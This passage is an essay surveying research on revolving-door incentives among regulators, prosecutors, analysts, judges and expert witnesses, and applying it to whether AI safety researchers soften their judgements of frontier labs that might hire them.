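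By their estimate, 49 per cent of staff in the 33 agencies who would otherwise earn just above the threshold stay below it. This figure describes staff senior enough for the rule to matter, and only 4.3 per cent of employees in these agencies ever earned within $5,000 below the threshold. The "marginal" employee, for whom staying below was barely worthwhile, gave up an estimated $6,400 a year, or 7.4 per cent of the average salary. Others who stayed below gave up less.

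The estimates also changed considerably between drafts. In July 2023, Kalmenovitz and colleagues put the share at 31 per cent and the sacrifice at $11,000. By October, after changing some of their statistical rules, they had reached the figures above.

The evidence that staff cluster below the salary threshold is much stronger than the evidence on the size of the cluster. The SEC's staff were exempt from the rule until 2014, and clustering appeared there only after the exemption ended. A 2007 law also barred congressional staff who earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary from lobbying their old employers for a year, and Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff then began to cluster below that level.

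The federal officials just below the threshold had received nearly 30 per cent more promotions than other employees whose pay came within $50,000 of it. Their progress slowed only as they approached the threshold, so they were not stuck there because of weak performance. Those who left government were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, although hardly anyone who left did so.

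Many senior officials, then, value a private career enough to make sacrifices for it in advance. Kalmenovitz and colleagues have weaker evidence that such officials also regulate more gently. The 33 agencies had about 15 per cent fewer paperwork regulations than the others, or roughly nine fewer than the average of 60, and companies spent 2.1 million fewer hours a month complying with them. But these agencies differ from the rest in many other ways, including their independence and the industries they oversee. The researchers acknowledge in the July draft that the factors behind the pile-up could themselves reduce the regulatory burden.

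Their better test uses the end of the SEC's exemption. From 2014, SEC enforcement lawyers just above a salary threshold were banned from contacting the agency for a year after leaving, while those just below it were not. The ban made private jobs worth less to the lawyers above the threshold. If hopes of such jobs make lawyers lenient, this group should have become stricter relative to the lawyers below. If lawyers are strict to impress future employers, it should have become less strict. The researchers followed 609 lawyers with salaries within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. Those above it became more active relative to those below, filing more contested lawsuits and more complaints alleging fraud.

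This result favours capture, but it has a selection problem of its own. The share of these lawyers below the threshold rose from 64 per cent before the change to 94 per cent after it, which implies only about 60 yearly records above the threshold in the later period. The lawyers who stayed above it may have been those who planned a career at the SEC and were already keen on enforcement. The analysis controls for each lawyer's office, year and length of service, but does not compare lawyers with their own earlier records.

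### Prosecutors who join law firms

Federal prosecutors have more money at stake. With ten years' experience they earn at most about $190,000, while partners at top law firms earn roughly $550,000, or $1.9 million if they own a share of the firm. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) covers 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled corporate cases in 16 districts between 2001 and mid-2025. Of these, 460 later went into private practice.

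Miller and Curry counted an outcome as lenient if the company avoided both a guilty plea and a trial, often through an agreement in which prosecutors held back charges. After adjusting for the type of case, the district and other factors, they put the chance of a lenient outcome at 37 per cent for prosecutors who later left for private practice and 30 per cent for the rest. Those who left also tended to obtain smaller fines, but this difference is less certain because it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in one version of the analysis that controls for changes over time.

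When one of the 500 largest American law firms defended the company, fines averaged $49,000 if the prosecutor later went into private practice and $147,000 if the prosecutor did not. The comparison covers any large firm, whether or not it ever hired the prosecutor, so the gap suggests leniency towards a whole class of possible employers. Miller and Curry did not find a similar gap in fines for financial institutions or publicly traded American companies, which makes the defendants' wealth a less likely explanation. They also looked for extra leniency towards clients of large firms in case outcomes, but found only a weak pattern that could be due to chance.

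Prosecutors do not receive corporate cases at random, so those bound for private practice may have handled different kinds of cases. Miller and Curry therefore examined the 6 per cent of cases in which defendants under the same docket number received different treatment. Prosecutors who later left were more lenient in these cases too, by six points. Miller and Curry could not determine whether these prosecutors had always been different. The comparison group also includes prosecutors who are still in office and may leave later, and probably some who wanted a law-firm job and never got one. If those prosecutors also became more lenient, the true effect of hoping for a job is larger than the gap between the groups.

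Prosecutors who are lenient towards companies may also be tough on the people who run them. Miller and Curry quote the federal judge Jed Rakoff, who thought that if the revolving door discouraged prosecutors from pursuing senior executives at all, this was "more than offset" by the career benefits of winning a conviction. Their data cover only prosecutions of organisations, so they could not test this.

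### Officials who were tougher before they left

Rakoff's point is close to the competence-signalling hypothesis, whose best-known evidence comes from the SEC. In 2015, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal reported that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had been more aggressive than their peers, judging by the settlements they won. DeHaan told Chicago Booth that these lawyers "get the toughest settlements" to show their talent, and that the law firms hire the best of them.

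He also acknowledged that the lawyers might have picked the cases that were easiest to win, or decided not to pursue certain companies at all. The SEC releases no data on how it selects and assigns cases, so he could not check. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that the finding does not show how lawyers treated particular defendants. A lawyer could have been tough in general but gentle with clients of the firm she hoped to join, much as the patent examiners were.

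Here too, it is hard to infer motive from a later hire. Talented lawyers win bigger settlements and get better offers, so those who leave would look tougher than those who stay even if none of them had tried to impress a law firm. This may also explain why deHaan's team and Kalmenovitz's reached opposite conclusions about the same agency. The lawyers who left may have been tougher than average because they were more able, but less tough than they would have been without the prospect of a private job.

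Research on bank regulators is also often cited as evidence against capture. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a networking website to collect the career histories of more than 35,000 regulators, covering 1988 to 2013. They found more movement between regulators and the private sector when enforcement was intense, which is hard to reconcile with firms rewarding lax enforcement. Seru told Chicago Booth that banks might be hiring away the most capable regulators to weaken oversight, or might simply want good people. But patterns over time can't show how one regulator treated one bank, so they don't rule out favours to particular employers.

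*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) studies executives employed by financial firms between 2001 and 2015 who had previously worked at any of six American financial regulators. Firms became safer after hiring them, with less volatile share prices and less debt, which suggests the firms may have wanted someone who understood the rules. The study found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before or after the hire. It could observe only public enforcement, so it concludes only that any trading of favours is "not flagrant".

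In a much broader study, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one who had worked in an executive branch agency. Firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left an agency within the past two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the appointee's knowledge, although they also found that simpler contracts signed after such appointments were more likely to be renegotiated at extra cost to the government. These results provide little evidence about what officials do for a firm while they hope to join it, because the firms won these contracts after the officials had changed jobs.

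Officials can also work harder while doing favours for firms that may later hire them. Miller and Curry describe a 2020 study by Shepherd and You, who found that congressional offices became more productive when they employed staff who would later become lobbyists, especially as those staff came closer to leaving. The same staff also gave lobbying firms more access than their colleagues did.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that conclusions about the revolving door can change with the agency. One difference that may matter is whether an official's strictness hurts the future employer. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC is not hurt by strict enforcement and may gain clients from it, so it can readily hire the SEC's strictest lawyer. A patent law firm has less reason to welcome a strict examiner, because a refusal disappoints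 its client. AI labs are more exposed still, since they are both the possible employers and the targets of the criticism. In this respect, safety researchers resemble the patent examiners more than the SEC lawyers, except when their strictness consists of technical work that a lab wants done.

### When leniency appears

The officials who showed leniency had a good deal of discretion. A patent examiner decides each application herself. Prosecutors of companies must weigh a long list of factors and can choose which facts to stress to their superiors. The agencies where staff kept their pay below the threshold were more likely to be able to write rules without White House review and file their own lawsuits. Kalmenovitz and colleagues don't claim that this independence caused staff to keep their pay down.

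AI safety researchers who publish independently have more discretion than any of these officials. They aren't assigned a lab's safety report to judge, and they can ignore it without explaining why. Economists can count an examiner's decisions because she must eventually rule on each application, but they have no such record of the reports a researcher chose not to discuss. Staff at an outside evaluator have less choice over what they examine, though they still choose how to word their conclusions.

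Weak review is the second condition. Supervisors at the patent office must sign off on examiners' work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and need their teams to produce decisions quickly. Miller and Curry found the clearest favouring of large law firms in fines, and speculate that this is because fines attract less attention than case outcomes. None of these studies measures the effect of stronger review. Kalmenovitz and colleagues calculate that doubling the downside of leniency for officials would halve leniency, but this follows almost directly from the form they assumed for that downside in their model.

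In AI safety, other researchers can rerun published tests on publicly available models, but they can't rerun an evaluator's private tests of an unreleased model. Hardly anyone reviews a decision not to write something. Leniency is therefore more likely to go undetected in private evaluations and in decisions to stay silent than in public technical findings.

The third condition, a small number of employers, has much less support. Former examiners went to law firms all over the country, and the prosecutors could choose among hundreds of large ones, yet both groups were still lenient. They did have a good idea of which firms might want to hire them, and they could see the firm's name when they made their decisions.

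Safety researchers know this about the frontier labs. There are only a few such labs, so a researcher who loses one lab's goodwill loses a larger share of their job prospects than a patent examiner who loses one law firm's. Jobs outside the labs weaken this pressure, especially where they pay nearly as well. If the patent results carry over, researchers who are looking for lab jobs should soften their public statements most, and more so while the labs are hiring heavily. Those content to stay where they are may not soften theirs at all.

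## Analysts and judges whose published opinions affect their next job

Safety researchers mostly publish opinions, so stock analysts, credit-rating analysts and appeal judges are a closer match than patent examiners and prosecutors, who decide the cases that reach them. The analysts and judges put their names to written judgements that a future employer can read. Economists can also compare many of the analysts' judgements with what happened later, and so measure mistakes as well as generosity.

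### Stock analysts and the companies they cover

A stock analyst at a brokerage publishes forecasts of a company's earnings, a target price for its shares and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell them. Companies sometimes hire the analysts who cover them. In *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie (2019) found that in the year before they moved, these analysts were more optimistic than other analysts about the company that hired them, in their forecasts, target prices and recommendations. They were also more pessimistic about companies that did not hire them and, according to Chicago Booth's account of the research, downgraded their future employers' competitors.

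General optimism would not explain why an analyst turned against other companies, so the pattern looks more like an effort to please one particular company. A researcher who hoped to join a particular AI lab could likewise go easy on that lab and be harder on its rivals. The total amount of criticism she published might not change, so anyone looking for an effect would have to count her criticisms of each lab separately.

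Lourie is cautious about the analysts' motives, writing that "more innocuous interpretations cannot be completely ruled out". He told Chicago Booth that a company interviewing an analyst already knows the analyst's opinion of it, and asked, "If your opinion isn't bullish, why would they hire you?" If companies hire analysts who already like them, part of the gap is a selection effect. He still thought that the chance of a job probably changes what analysts write, even if they mean no harm.

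Some of these analysts may already have been discussing jobs with the companies they wrote about. American rules required them to disclose any actual, material conflict of interest, which should have covered such talks. For an earlier draft, *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2014), Lourie read hundreds of reports by analysts who later moved and found no disclosures. He knew of only one case of action against such an analyst, who had been interviewing with a company while publishing reports on it. Without disclosures, nobody can tell which analysts were negotiating an offer and which only wanted one.

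*Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) came closer to isolating the effect of hoping for a job, because it identified possible employers without relying on later hires. Bank analysts are unusual in that many of the banks they cover have stock research departments and could hire them. These analysts also cover financial companies without such departments. The study compared each analyst's forecasts for the two groups between 1999 and 2006. It used analysts already at the top banks as a benchmark, since they had less reason to want a move.

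The analysts' first forecast of a possible employer's earnings each year was relatively optimistic, and their last was relatively pessimistic. They did not show this pattern with companies unlikely to hire them. The pattern suits a bank's managers, who enjoy high expectations early in the year and then like to announce earnings that beat the final forecast. Analysts who showed it more strongly with possible employers were also more likely to move to a more prestigious firm.

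A test for optimism alone would have missed half of the favour, and it could also miss favours to AI labs. A dramatic warning about the power of a lab's new model may sound critical and still be good publicity for the lab, so a harsh tone does not prove that the author no longer cares what the lab thinks.

In the 2003 Global Settlement with regulators, ten of the largest banks paid nearly $1.4 billion over biased research and had to stop using investment banking revenue to subsidise research. Banks' research spending fell by more than 40 per cent from its 2000 level, and the number of analysts fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Horton and colleagues found that the pattern of flattering forecasts grew stronger after jobs became scarcer. Patent examiners, by contrast, were most lenient towards future employers when private employment was growing fast.

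The two results are compatible. A shortage of jobs lowers everyone's chances, but it can also make one employer's goodwill matter more, and it leaves people with worse alternatives. A hiring freeze at the labs might therefore make researchers more careful instead of freeing them to speak. The evidence for this is weak because the Settlement changed much else about the business. Banks with research departments may also have brought more trade to the analysts' current employers, although Horton and colleagues found the two groups of companies very similar in size, risk and share trading.

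### Credit ratings and the investment banks

Rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's scale has 21 steps, called notches, from Aaa down to C. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left to work at firms they had rated. They used other agencies' ratings to estimate what an unbiased rating would have been.

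The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. The average inflation was 0.18 to 0.23 notches, according to Chicago Booth, about the same as rating one firm in five a notch too high. Judged against market measures of the firms' credit, the analysts' ratings also became less informative. They should have become more informative if the analysts had raised them because they knew something good about the firms.

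Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that these analysts inflated the ratings of the other firms they covered. The patent examiners, by contrast, were also generous to firms near the one that eventually hired them. The analysts seem to have favoured a particular employer they hoped to join, rather than being generous to everyone out of a general wish to leave for industry.

Elisabeth Kempf reached a more optimistic conclusion about rating analysts in *The Job Rating Game*. She linked 245 analysts at Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securities backed by mortgages and other loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. She measured accuracy by how many notches Moody's had moved each rating after three years. A separate team at Moody's made those changes, so the original analyst could not hide a mistake. She compared analysts only with colleagues who rated the same type of security in the same half-year.

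More accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank. In any half-year, an analyst had about a 7 per cent chance of joining one by the end of the next half-year. The chance was 5.5 percentage points higher for an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation better. The result also held when Kempf measured accuracy by the losses that investors eventually suffered.

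Banks could still have been hiring analysts who were already good. To check, Kempf used 18 cases in which a bank began to sell a type of security it had not handled before. When a bank moved into student loans, for example, analysts who rated student-loan securities gained better job prospects than those who rated car loans. Around the time the bank announced its move, the affected analysts' average error fell by about one notch relative to the others', and the improvement came from those whose age and education made a move to a bank most likely. In the published version, she estimated that accuracy improves by 38 to 44 per cent when an analyst's chance of a bank job rises by one standard deviation.

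The analysts were the same before and after, and the banks had not offered them anything. So an expected reward can improve published judgements, as the competence-signalling hypothesis predicts.

### How both findings can be true

Suppose that most analysts misrate securities by three notches on average. One of them wants a bank job, so she works harder and cuts her average error to two. But on one deal in twenty, she is rating securities for a bank that is interviewing her, and she rates them three notches too high. Her overall average error is 2.05 notches, still far lower than her colleagues'. Researchers who studied all her ratings would conclude that the revolving door had made her better at her job, but they would find favouritism if they looked only at her ratings for her future employer.

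Kempf found that optimistic ratings did not generally help an analyst get hired. They did help her get hired by the bank whose deal she was rating, if the move came soon afterwards, but even then accuracy had about four times as large an effect. The economics site ProMarket reported another of Kempf's findings, that the quality of analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities fell just before they left. Kempf suggests that much of the disagreement in research on the revolving door arises because studies of everything a person did before leaving tend to find good work, while studies of how the person treated the eventual employer tend to find capture.

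She considers the favours a minor problem because they were rare. Of the 66 analysts who joined a prestigious bank, only 14 had rated that bank's securities in their last year at Moody's. Most had impressed the banks with work on other banks' deals.

There are so few frontier labs that a safety researcher who writes about them is usually writing about a possible employer. Kempf found favouritism in this situation, which was unusual at Moody's but is normal in AI safety. Her results suggest that a researcher who wants a lab job will do more careful work in general, but will be least reliable about the lab she is talking to about a job.

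### Whether optimism or accuracy pays

People have a reason to flatter only if they believe it works. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tested whether it helped stock analysts' careers. They tracked about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Each year, they classed the ten brokerages with the most top-ranked analysts as prestigious. They counted a move into that group as a promotion and a move out of it as a demotion.

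The most accurate analysts were 52 per cent more likely than others to move up, and the least accurate were 62 per cent more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic were 90 per cent more likely to move up and 38 per cent less likely to move down. These percentages exaggerate the stakes because promotions were rare. Under 3 per cent of experienced analysts at ordinary firms moved up in a year, and being among the most optimistic raised that chance by about 2.5 percentage points.

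The banks in Kempf's study valued accuracy because it showed a skill they could use, such as designing new securities. Brokerages had a more direct interest in good news, because they earned commissions when clients bought shares and many also earned fees for bringing companies to the stock market. When an analyst covered companies that her own firm had brought to market, inaccuracy hurt her career less and optimism protected it more. Accuracy also mattered less during the boom of 1996 to 2000. Both results are weaker than the main ones because they pass only a loose test of statistical significance.

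Hong and Kubik mention the case of Jonathan Cohen, who valued technology stocks by traditional methods and would not go along with managers' figures. He left Merrill Lynch, one of the largest brokerages, and Merrill replaced him with Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow managers' projections. After the stocks Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill gave him Microsoft to cover, a highly desirable assignment. Analysts all over Wall Street would have noticed this and understood what the firm wanted without being told.

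These data show which analysts got ahead, but not whether any of them changed a forecast to do so, and some of the optimists were no doubt sincere. Still, an ambitious analyst who concluded that optimism helped would have been right. There is no comparable record of which safety researchers the labs have hired and what they had written beforehand, so the belief that criticism hurts an applicant could be wrong.

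### Judges who hope for the Supreme Court

American federal appeals judges serve for life, so a president can't dismiss them but can promote one to the Supreme Court when a seat opens. In *Courting the President*, Black and Owens (2016) used these vacancies to test whether ambition changes how judges vote. They defined contenders as judges who had appeared on a president's short list, and compared their votes while a seat was open with their votes at other times.

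| A contender's estimated chance of | No vacancy | Vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in line with the president's ideology | 42% | 51% |
| Voting for the United States government when it is a party | 27% | 54% |
| Writing a dissent | 8% | 18% |

Black and Owens saw none of these changes among judges who never made a short list, so vacancies did not simply make all judges more political. The comparison avoids most of the problems with evidence from later hires because it follows the same people as a job comes within reach and includes many who never got the job. Selection could still exaggerate the change among contenders if presidents added judges to their lists because of votes cast during a vacancy.

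The judges also became more outspoken. Black and Owens think a dissent appeals to a contender because it lets the judge state a position plainly and without compromise, for the president's staff to read. Ambition moves people towards whatever they think the person making the appointment wants, so it does not always make them bland.

Evidence from the second Trump administration supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. Klerman (2026), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, examined rulings on challenges to the administration's immigration policies in 2025. Lower-court judges appointed by Trump who were aged 55 or under, and so young enough to hope for promotion, sided with the government 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those over 55. Age made almost no difference among judges appointed by Democrats, who could not expect a promotion from Trump.

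These percentages come from ten votes by the younger judges and nine by the older ones, and Klerman acknowledges that the younger judges may simply have different views. He cites a study by Brown, Epstein and Gulati that found a similar gap between younger and older Republican appointees in gun cases. He also cites a study by Choi, Gulati and Posner that found no significant difference by age among Trump's appointees in religious-freedom cases. He suspects that judges audition more in cases that matter to the president and get a lot of press.

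### When nobody can check the answer

An earnings forecast can be checked within a year, when the company announces its earnings. Loan ratings take longer to check because loans take longer to fail, but with thousands of ratings Kempf could tell good analysts from bad ones. Judges' votes can't be checked against an outcome in this way. Kempf notes that nobody knows how harsh a judge or a lawyer should be, which makes it hard to tell whether a new employer wanted their skill or their bias.

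Most claims about a lab's safety are more like a judge's vote than an analyst's forecast, because no later announcement will settle whether a lab's safeguards are good enough or whether its managers were reckless to release a model. Some claims can be checked, such as test results on models that anyone can use, or dated predictions of what the next model will be able to do.

Even a precise estimate is hard to check when there are few cases. Suppose one researcher thinks that each release has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and another thinks 10 per cent. A listener who starts out trusting them equally should put the chance that the first is right at only 70 per cent after ten releases without an accident. After a hundred such releases the listener could be almost certain, but the labs may have changed their methods several times by then.

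The lack of a check mostly makes softening more likely, because it weakens the reward for being right. In Kempf's model, a bank hires analysts whose measured performance clears a certain bar. The amount that a little more effort adds to an analyst's chance of being hired is

*ᾱφ* / *σ*,

where *ᾱ* is the average ability of analysts, *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at the hiring bar, and *σ* is the spread of measured performance, including luck and measurement error. If the bank hires the same share of analysts but *σ* doubles because performance is harder to measure, extra effort is worth half as much. A lab that can't tell whether a candidate's verdict on its safety was right has little basis for rewarding good judgement. It can still see at once whether the verdict was friendly.

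Some evidence from finance supports this. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts who sought managers' favour with forecasts that began high and ended low were less likely to lose their jobs, and the advantage was greater when the company's earnings were hard to predict. Lourie's results may also fit, but the support is shaky. His published article reports a bias in recommendations, target prices and earnings forecasts, whereas Horton and colleagues describe his early draft as finding a bias in the first two but none in earnings forecasts, which are the easiest to mark as wrong.

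Being able to check an answer protects honest work only if employers or readers penalise mistakes. Anyone could compare an analyst's forecasts with the announced earnings, yet Horton and colleagues found flattery in those forecasts. Brokerages could see which of their analysts were inaccurate, but were more forgiving of errors about companies that were their own clients.

When checks on published opinions are weak, both exaggerated criticism and flattery are hard to catch and measure. Cornaggia and colleagues needed other agencies' ratings to show that an analyst had been generous, and Kempf needed the later corrections. Most opinions about AI labs have no reliable second score to compare them with, so a lack of proof that researchers soften their views is weak evidence that they don't. Black and Owens didn't need a correct answer because they compared the same judges before and during a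 vacancy. A similar study could compare what researchers wrote about a lab before it opened a fellowship with what they wrote while their applications were pending.

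## Experiments on expected rewards and judgement

Career records show what people decided or published, but not what they privately thought. A patent examiner who grants a weak patent to a future employer may know it is weak or may have come to think it is good. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by giving an incentive to some people at random, so that those with and without it are alike on average, and then paying everyone to state their true beliefs.

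Suppose a researcher would rate a lab's safeguards four out of ten if she had no prospect of a job there. After months of hoping for one, she sincerely rates them five, and in public she says six. In an anonymous survey she would answer five, because anonymity would remove the self-censorship but not the change in her belief, which she may not know about.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

In competitive debating, the organisers randomly assign each person a side, so debaters can't pick the side they already believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before the debate began. They estimated the probability that factual statements favouring one side or the other were true. They also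 estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates on the same topic in other rooms, so confidence in their own skill should not have affected the answer.

The two sides held the same factual beliefs on average at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side thought the facts were more favourable to itself, and the gap between them was 7 percentage points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in confidence was 6 points. Debaters' political leanings made a smaller difference to their factual beliefs, under 5 points. The way they divided money between charities related to the topic hardly changed before the debate.

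An hour of hearing the other side did little to bring the debaters' views closer. The gap on facts narrowed to 5 points, a change that could be due to chance, and the gap in confidence did not narrow. At the two online tournaments, the gap on facts was still 80 per cent as large the next day.

The debaters could win a prize for accurate answers. If a debater gave a statement a probability of *r* per cent, her chance of winning was

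1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²,

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Under this rule, her best answer is what she really believes. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not shrink the gap on facts. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but this too could be chance.

The higher prize is a limited test of whether debaters reported their true beliefs, because small distortions barely reduce the chance of winning. A debater who believed 60 per cent and reported 67 would lower her chance by only half a percentage point, which is worth about 25 cents when the prize is €50. But the debaters had little to gain from misreporting, since the surveys did not count towards their scores. The most likely explanation is that most of them believed what they wrote.

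Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to the debaters' preparation. Debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and did not correct for having searched harder for them. An applicant who writes a page on why she wants to work at a lab is doing something similar, although she chose the lab herself and may have liked it already. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side also scored higher, so sincere belief seems to help people persuade. The gap on facts was smaller among more experienced debaters, at about 4 points compared with 10 among the rest, but experience did not reduce the gap in confidence.

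A promised payment can also change beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues review an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017) in which 99 people played a game about financial advice. Those who had been offered a commission for recommending one investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. They bore the consequences of that choice, so insincerity is unlikely to explain it. However, the debaters' average shift was only about a fifth of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals' preference for striking results may have inflated the laboratory figures.

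### Learning the facts before the role

Practising lawyers' forecasts for their own cases lean towards their clients, but Spamann (2024) notes an objection by Eigen and Listokin that lawyers choose which side to work for. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a series of experiments that avoided this problem by assigning sides at random. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, judged what settlement would be fair, and guessed what a real judge had awarded. They received a small reward for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

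In a 1995 version with 94 participants, some learned their role before reading the evidence, while others learned it only after reading the evidence and making their guesses. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made, which is the idea behind this design. Pairs who learned their roles first were less likely to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, but a substantially smaller effect. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, learning the role first in the repeat widened the gap between the two sides by 0.65 standard deviations for the fair settlement and 0.39 for the judge's award.

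If this carries over to AI safety, researchers who assess a lab's safety report before they think of applying there should judge it more reliably than those who first read it while preparing an application.

Babcock and colleagues also tested a remedy on 98 business students. They asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Among these students, the two sides' guesses differed by about $4,700 and 4 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with $21,800 and 35 per cent among the others. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments, because they expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. So a safety researcher who hopes to join a lab would probably gain more from writing down the best case against the lab than from a warning about her incentives.

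### Experts and the side that hires them

Unlike the students, forensic psychologists have a professional duty to be impartial. In a 2013 study, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same group of sex offenders from their case files. They led some to believe that the defence had hired them, and others that the prosecution had.

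The experts first attended a free training course, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Three weeks later they returned, spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who presented one side's view, and scored the files for $400. In the three main cases, experts working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on a 40-point psychopathy checklist than those working for the defence. In research settings, two scorers come within two points of each other 92 per cent of the time. Murrie and colleagues paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert and found that the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs, whereas ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in under 3 per cent. The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations.

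The blog article *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) adds that on a second test, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement, the differences between prosecution and defence experts were statistically significant in only one of the four cases. Scores also varied widely within each side. In one case the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34, so many experts on opposite sides would have agreed.

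According to the same article, the lawyer hinted to both groups that more work might follow if the job went well, which gave the experts a future reward to expect. Because every expert heard the hint, the experiment can't separate its effect on their bias from the effects of the $400, the one-sided talk or a feeling of being on a team.

The experimenters also did not measure what the experts privately believed. When asked afterwards who was vulnerable to this bias, the experts mostly named people unlike themselves. Those in public institutions suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. This suggests they had not noticed any bias in their own scores, although experts who had knowingly adjusted their scores might also have blamed others.

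Random assignment rules out selection effects inside the experiment, but they still occur in real cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about whose requests they would accept in death-penalty cases. Most would work for anyone, but 9 per cent would work for the defence and not the prosecution, while none would do the reverse. The 9 per cent opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. So experts can choose a side that suits their views and then move further towards it, and people who join AI labs could do the same.

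Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an ambiguous allegation of child abuse. Each participant was told they had been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly. But participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer did. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1, and only just statistically significant. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier studies that used the same materials. One found a bias towards the hiring side and the other did not.

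If the difference in emphasis is real, two researchers could give a lab's safety report the same grade but emphasize different facts. Anyone who compared only the grades would miss the effect.

### Gifts received and rewards to come

Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, studied gifts that people had already received. The American Economic Association reports that 740 students in Munich took part. Some were paid a fixed wage to choose between two sellers' products for a client. The products were lotteries with known payoffs, and one seller could give the decision maker a small gift before the choice. Everyone was anonymous and changed partners after each round, so nobody could hope for another gift in return.

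When the giver's product was plainly worse, the students still chose it almost half the time, compared with less than 10 per cent when gifts were impossible. The gift changed their choices without changing their beliefs about the products. When Malmendier and Schmidt paid them to estimate how often they had picked the product their client would have preferred, their estimates were accurate on average.

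In the main version, neither the sellers nor the client ever learned which product a student had picked. The students repaid the gift anyway, so a researcher who feels indebted to a lab may go easy on it even in an anonymous survey. A researcher who holds back only because she hopes for a job would have no reason to do so in that survey, because the lab couldn't tell that she had held back. Anonymity should therefore reduce deliberate self-censorship for an expected reward more than it reduces leniency out of gratitude for a past one.

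The students also punished sellers who could have given a gift and didn't. When such a seller's product was the better one, they chose it less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent when gifts were impossible. This complicates the test of whether people speak more freely once they give up on a job. A researcher who starts to criticise a lab after it rejects her may be saying what she thought all along, or she may be retaliating for the rejection.

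Other experiments include the possibility of future rewards. Malmendier and Schmidt describe games by Abbink and colleagues in which one player could bribe another to make a decision that harmed everyone else. Bribery could continue when the same two players dealt with each other repeatedly, and rotating the players significantly reduced it. These results support the idea that a continuing relationship can sustain favours, but the players exchanged actual bribes.

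A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to ordinary business. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who wanted more work had a reason to please them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for some plants and followed the results for two years. According to the evaluation organisation 3ie, 233 of the 473 plants in the sample came under the new system. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked some of the auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

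Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Honest errors would not cluster just below a limit, so many of the auditors probably knew their figures were false. The new system made them report more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the auditors' dependence on repeat business.

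None of these experiments offered the prospect of a job to only some participants. In an AI safety version, junior researchers could all review the same safety report, with a random half told beforehand that a lab with open positions would read their signed reviews. Everyone would also privately forecast how many of the report's test results an independent team could reproduce, with a prize for accuracy. Softer reviews alone would mean that the prospect of a job had changed only what the researchers said, whereas softer reviews with more optimistic forecasts would mean that it had also changed what they believed.

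### Small stakes and short horizons

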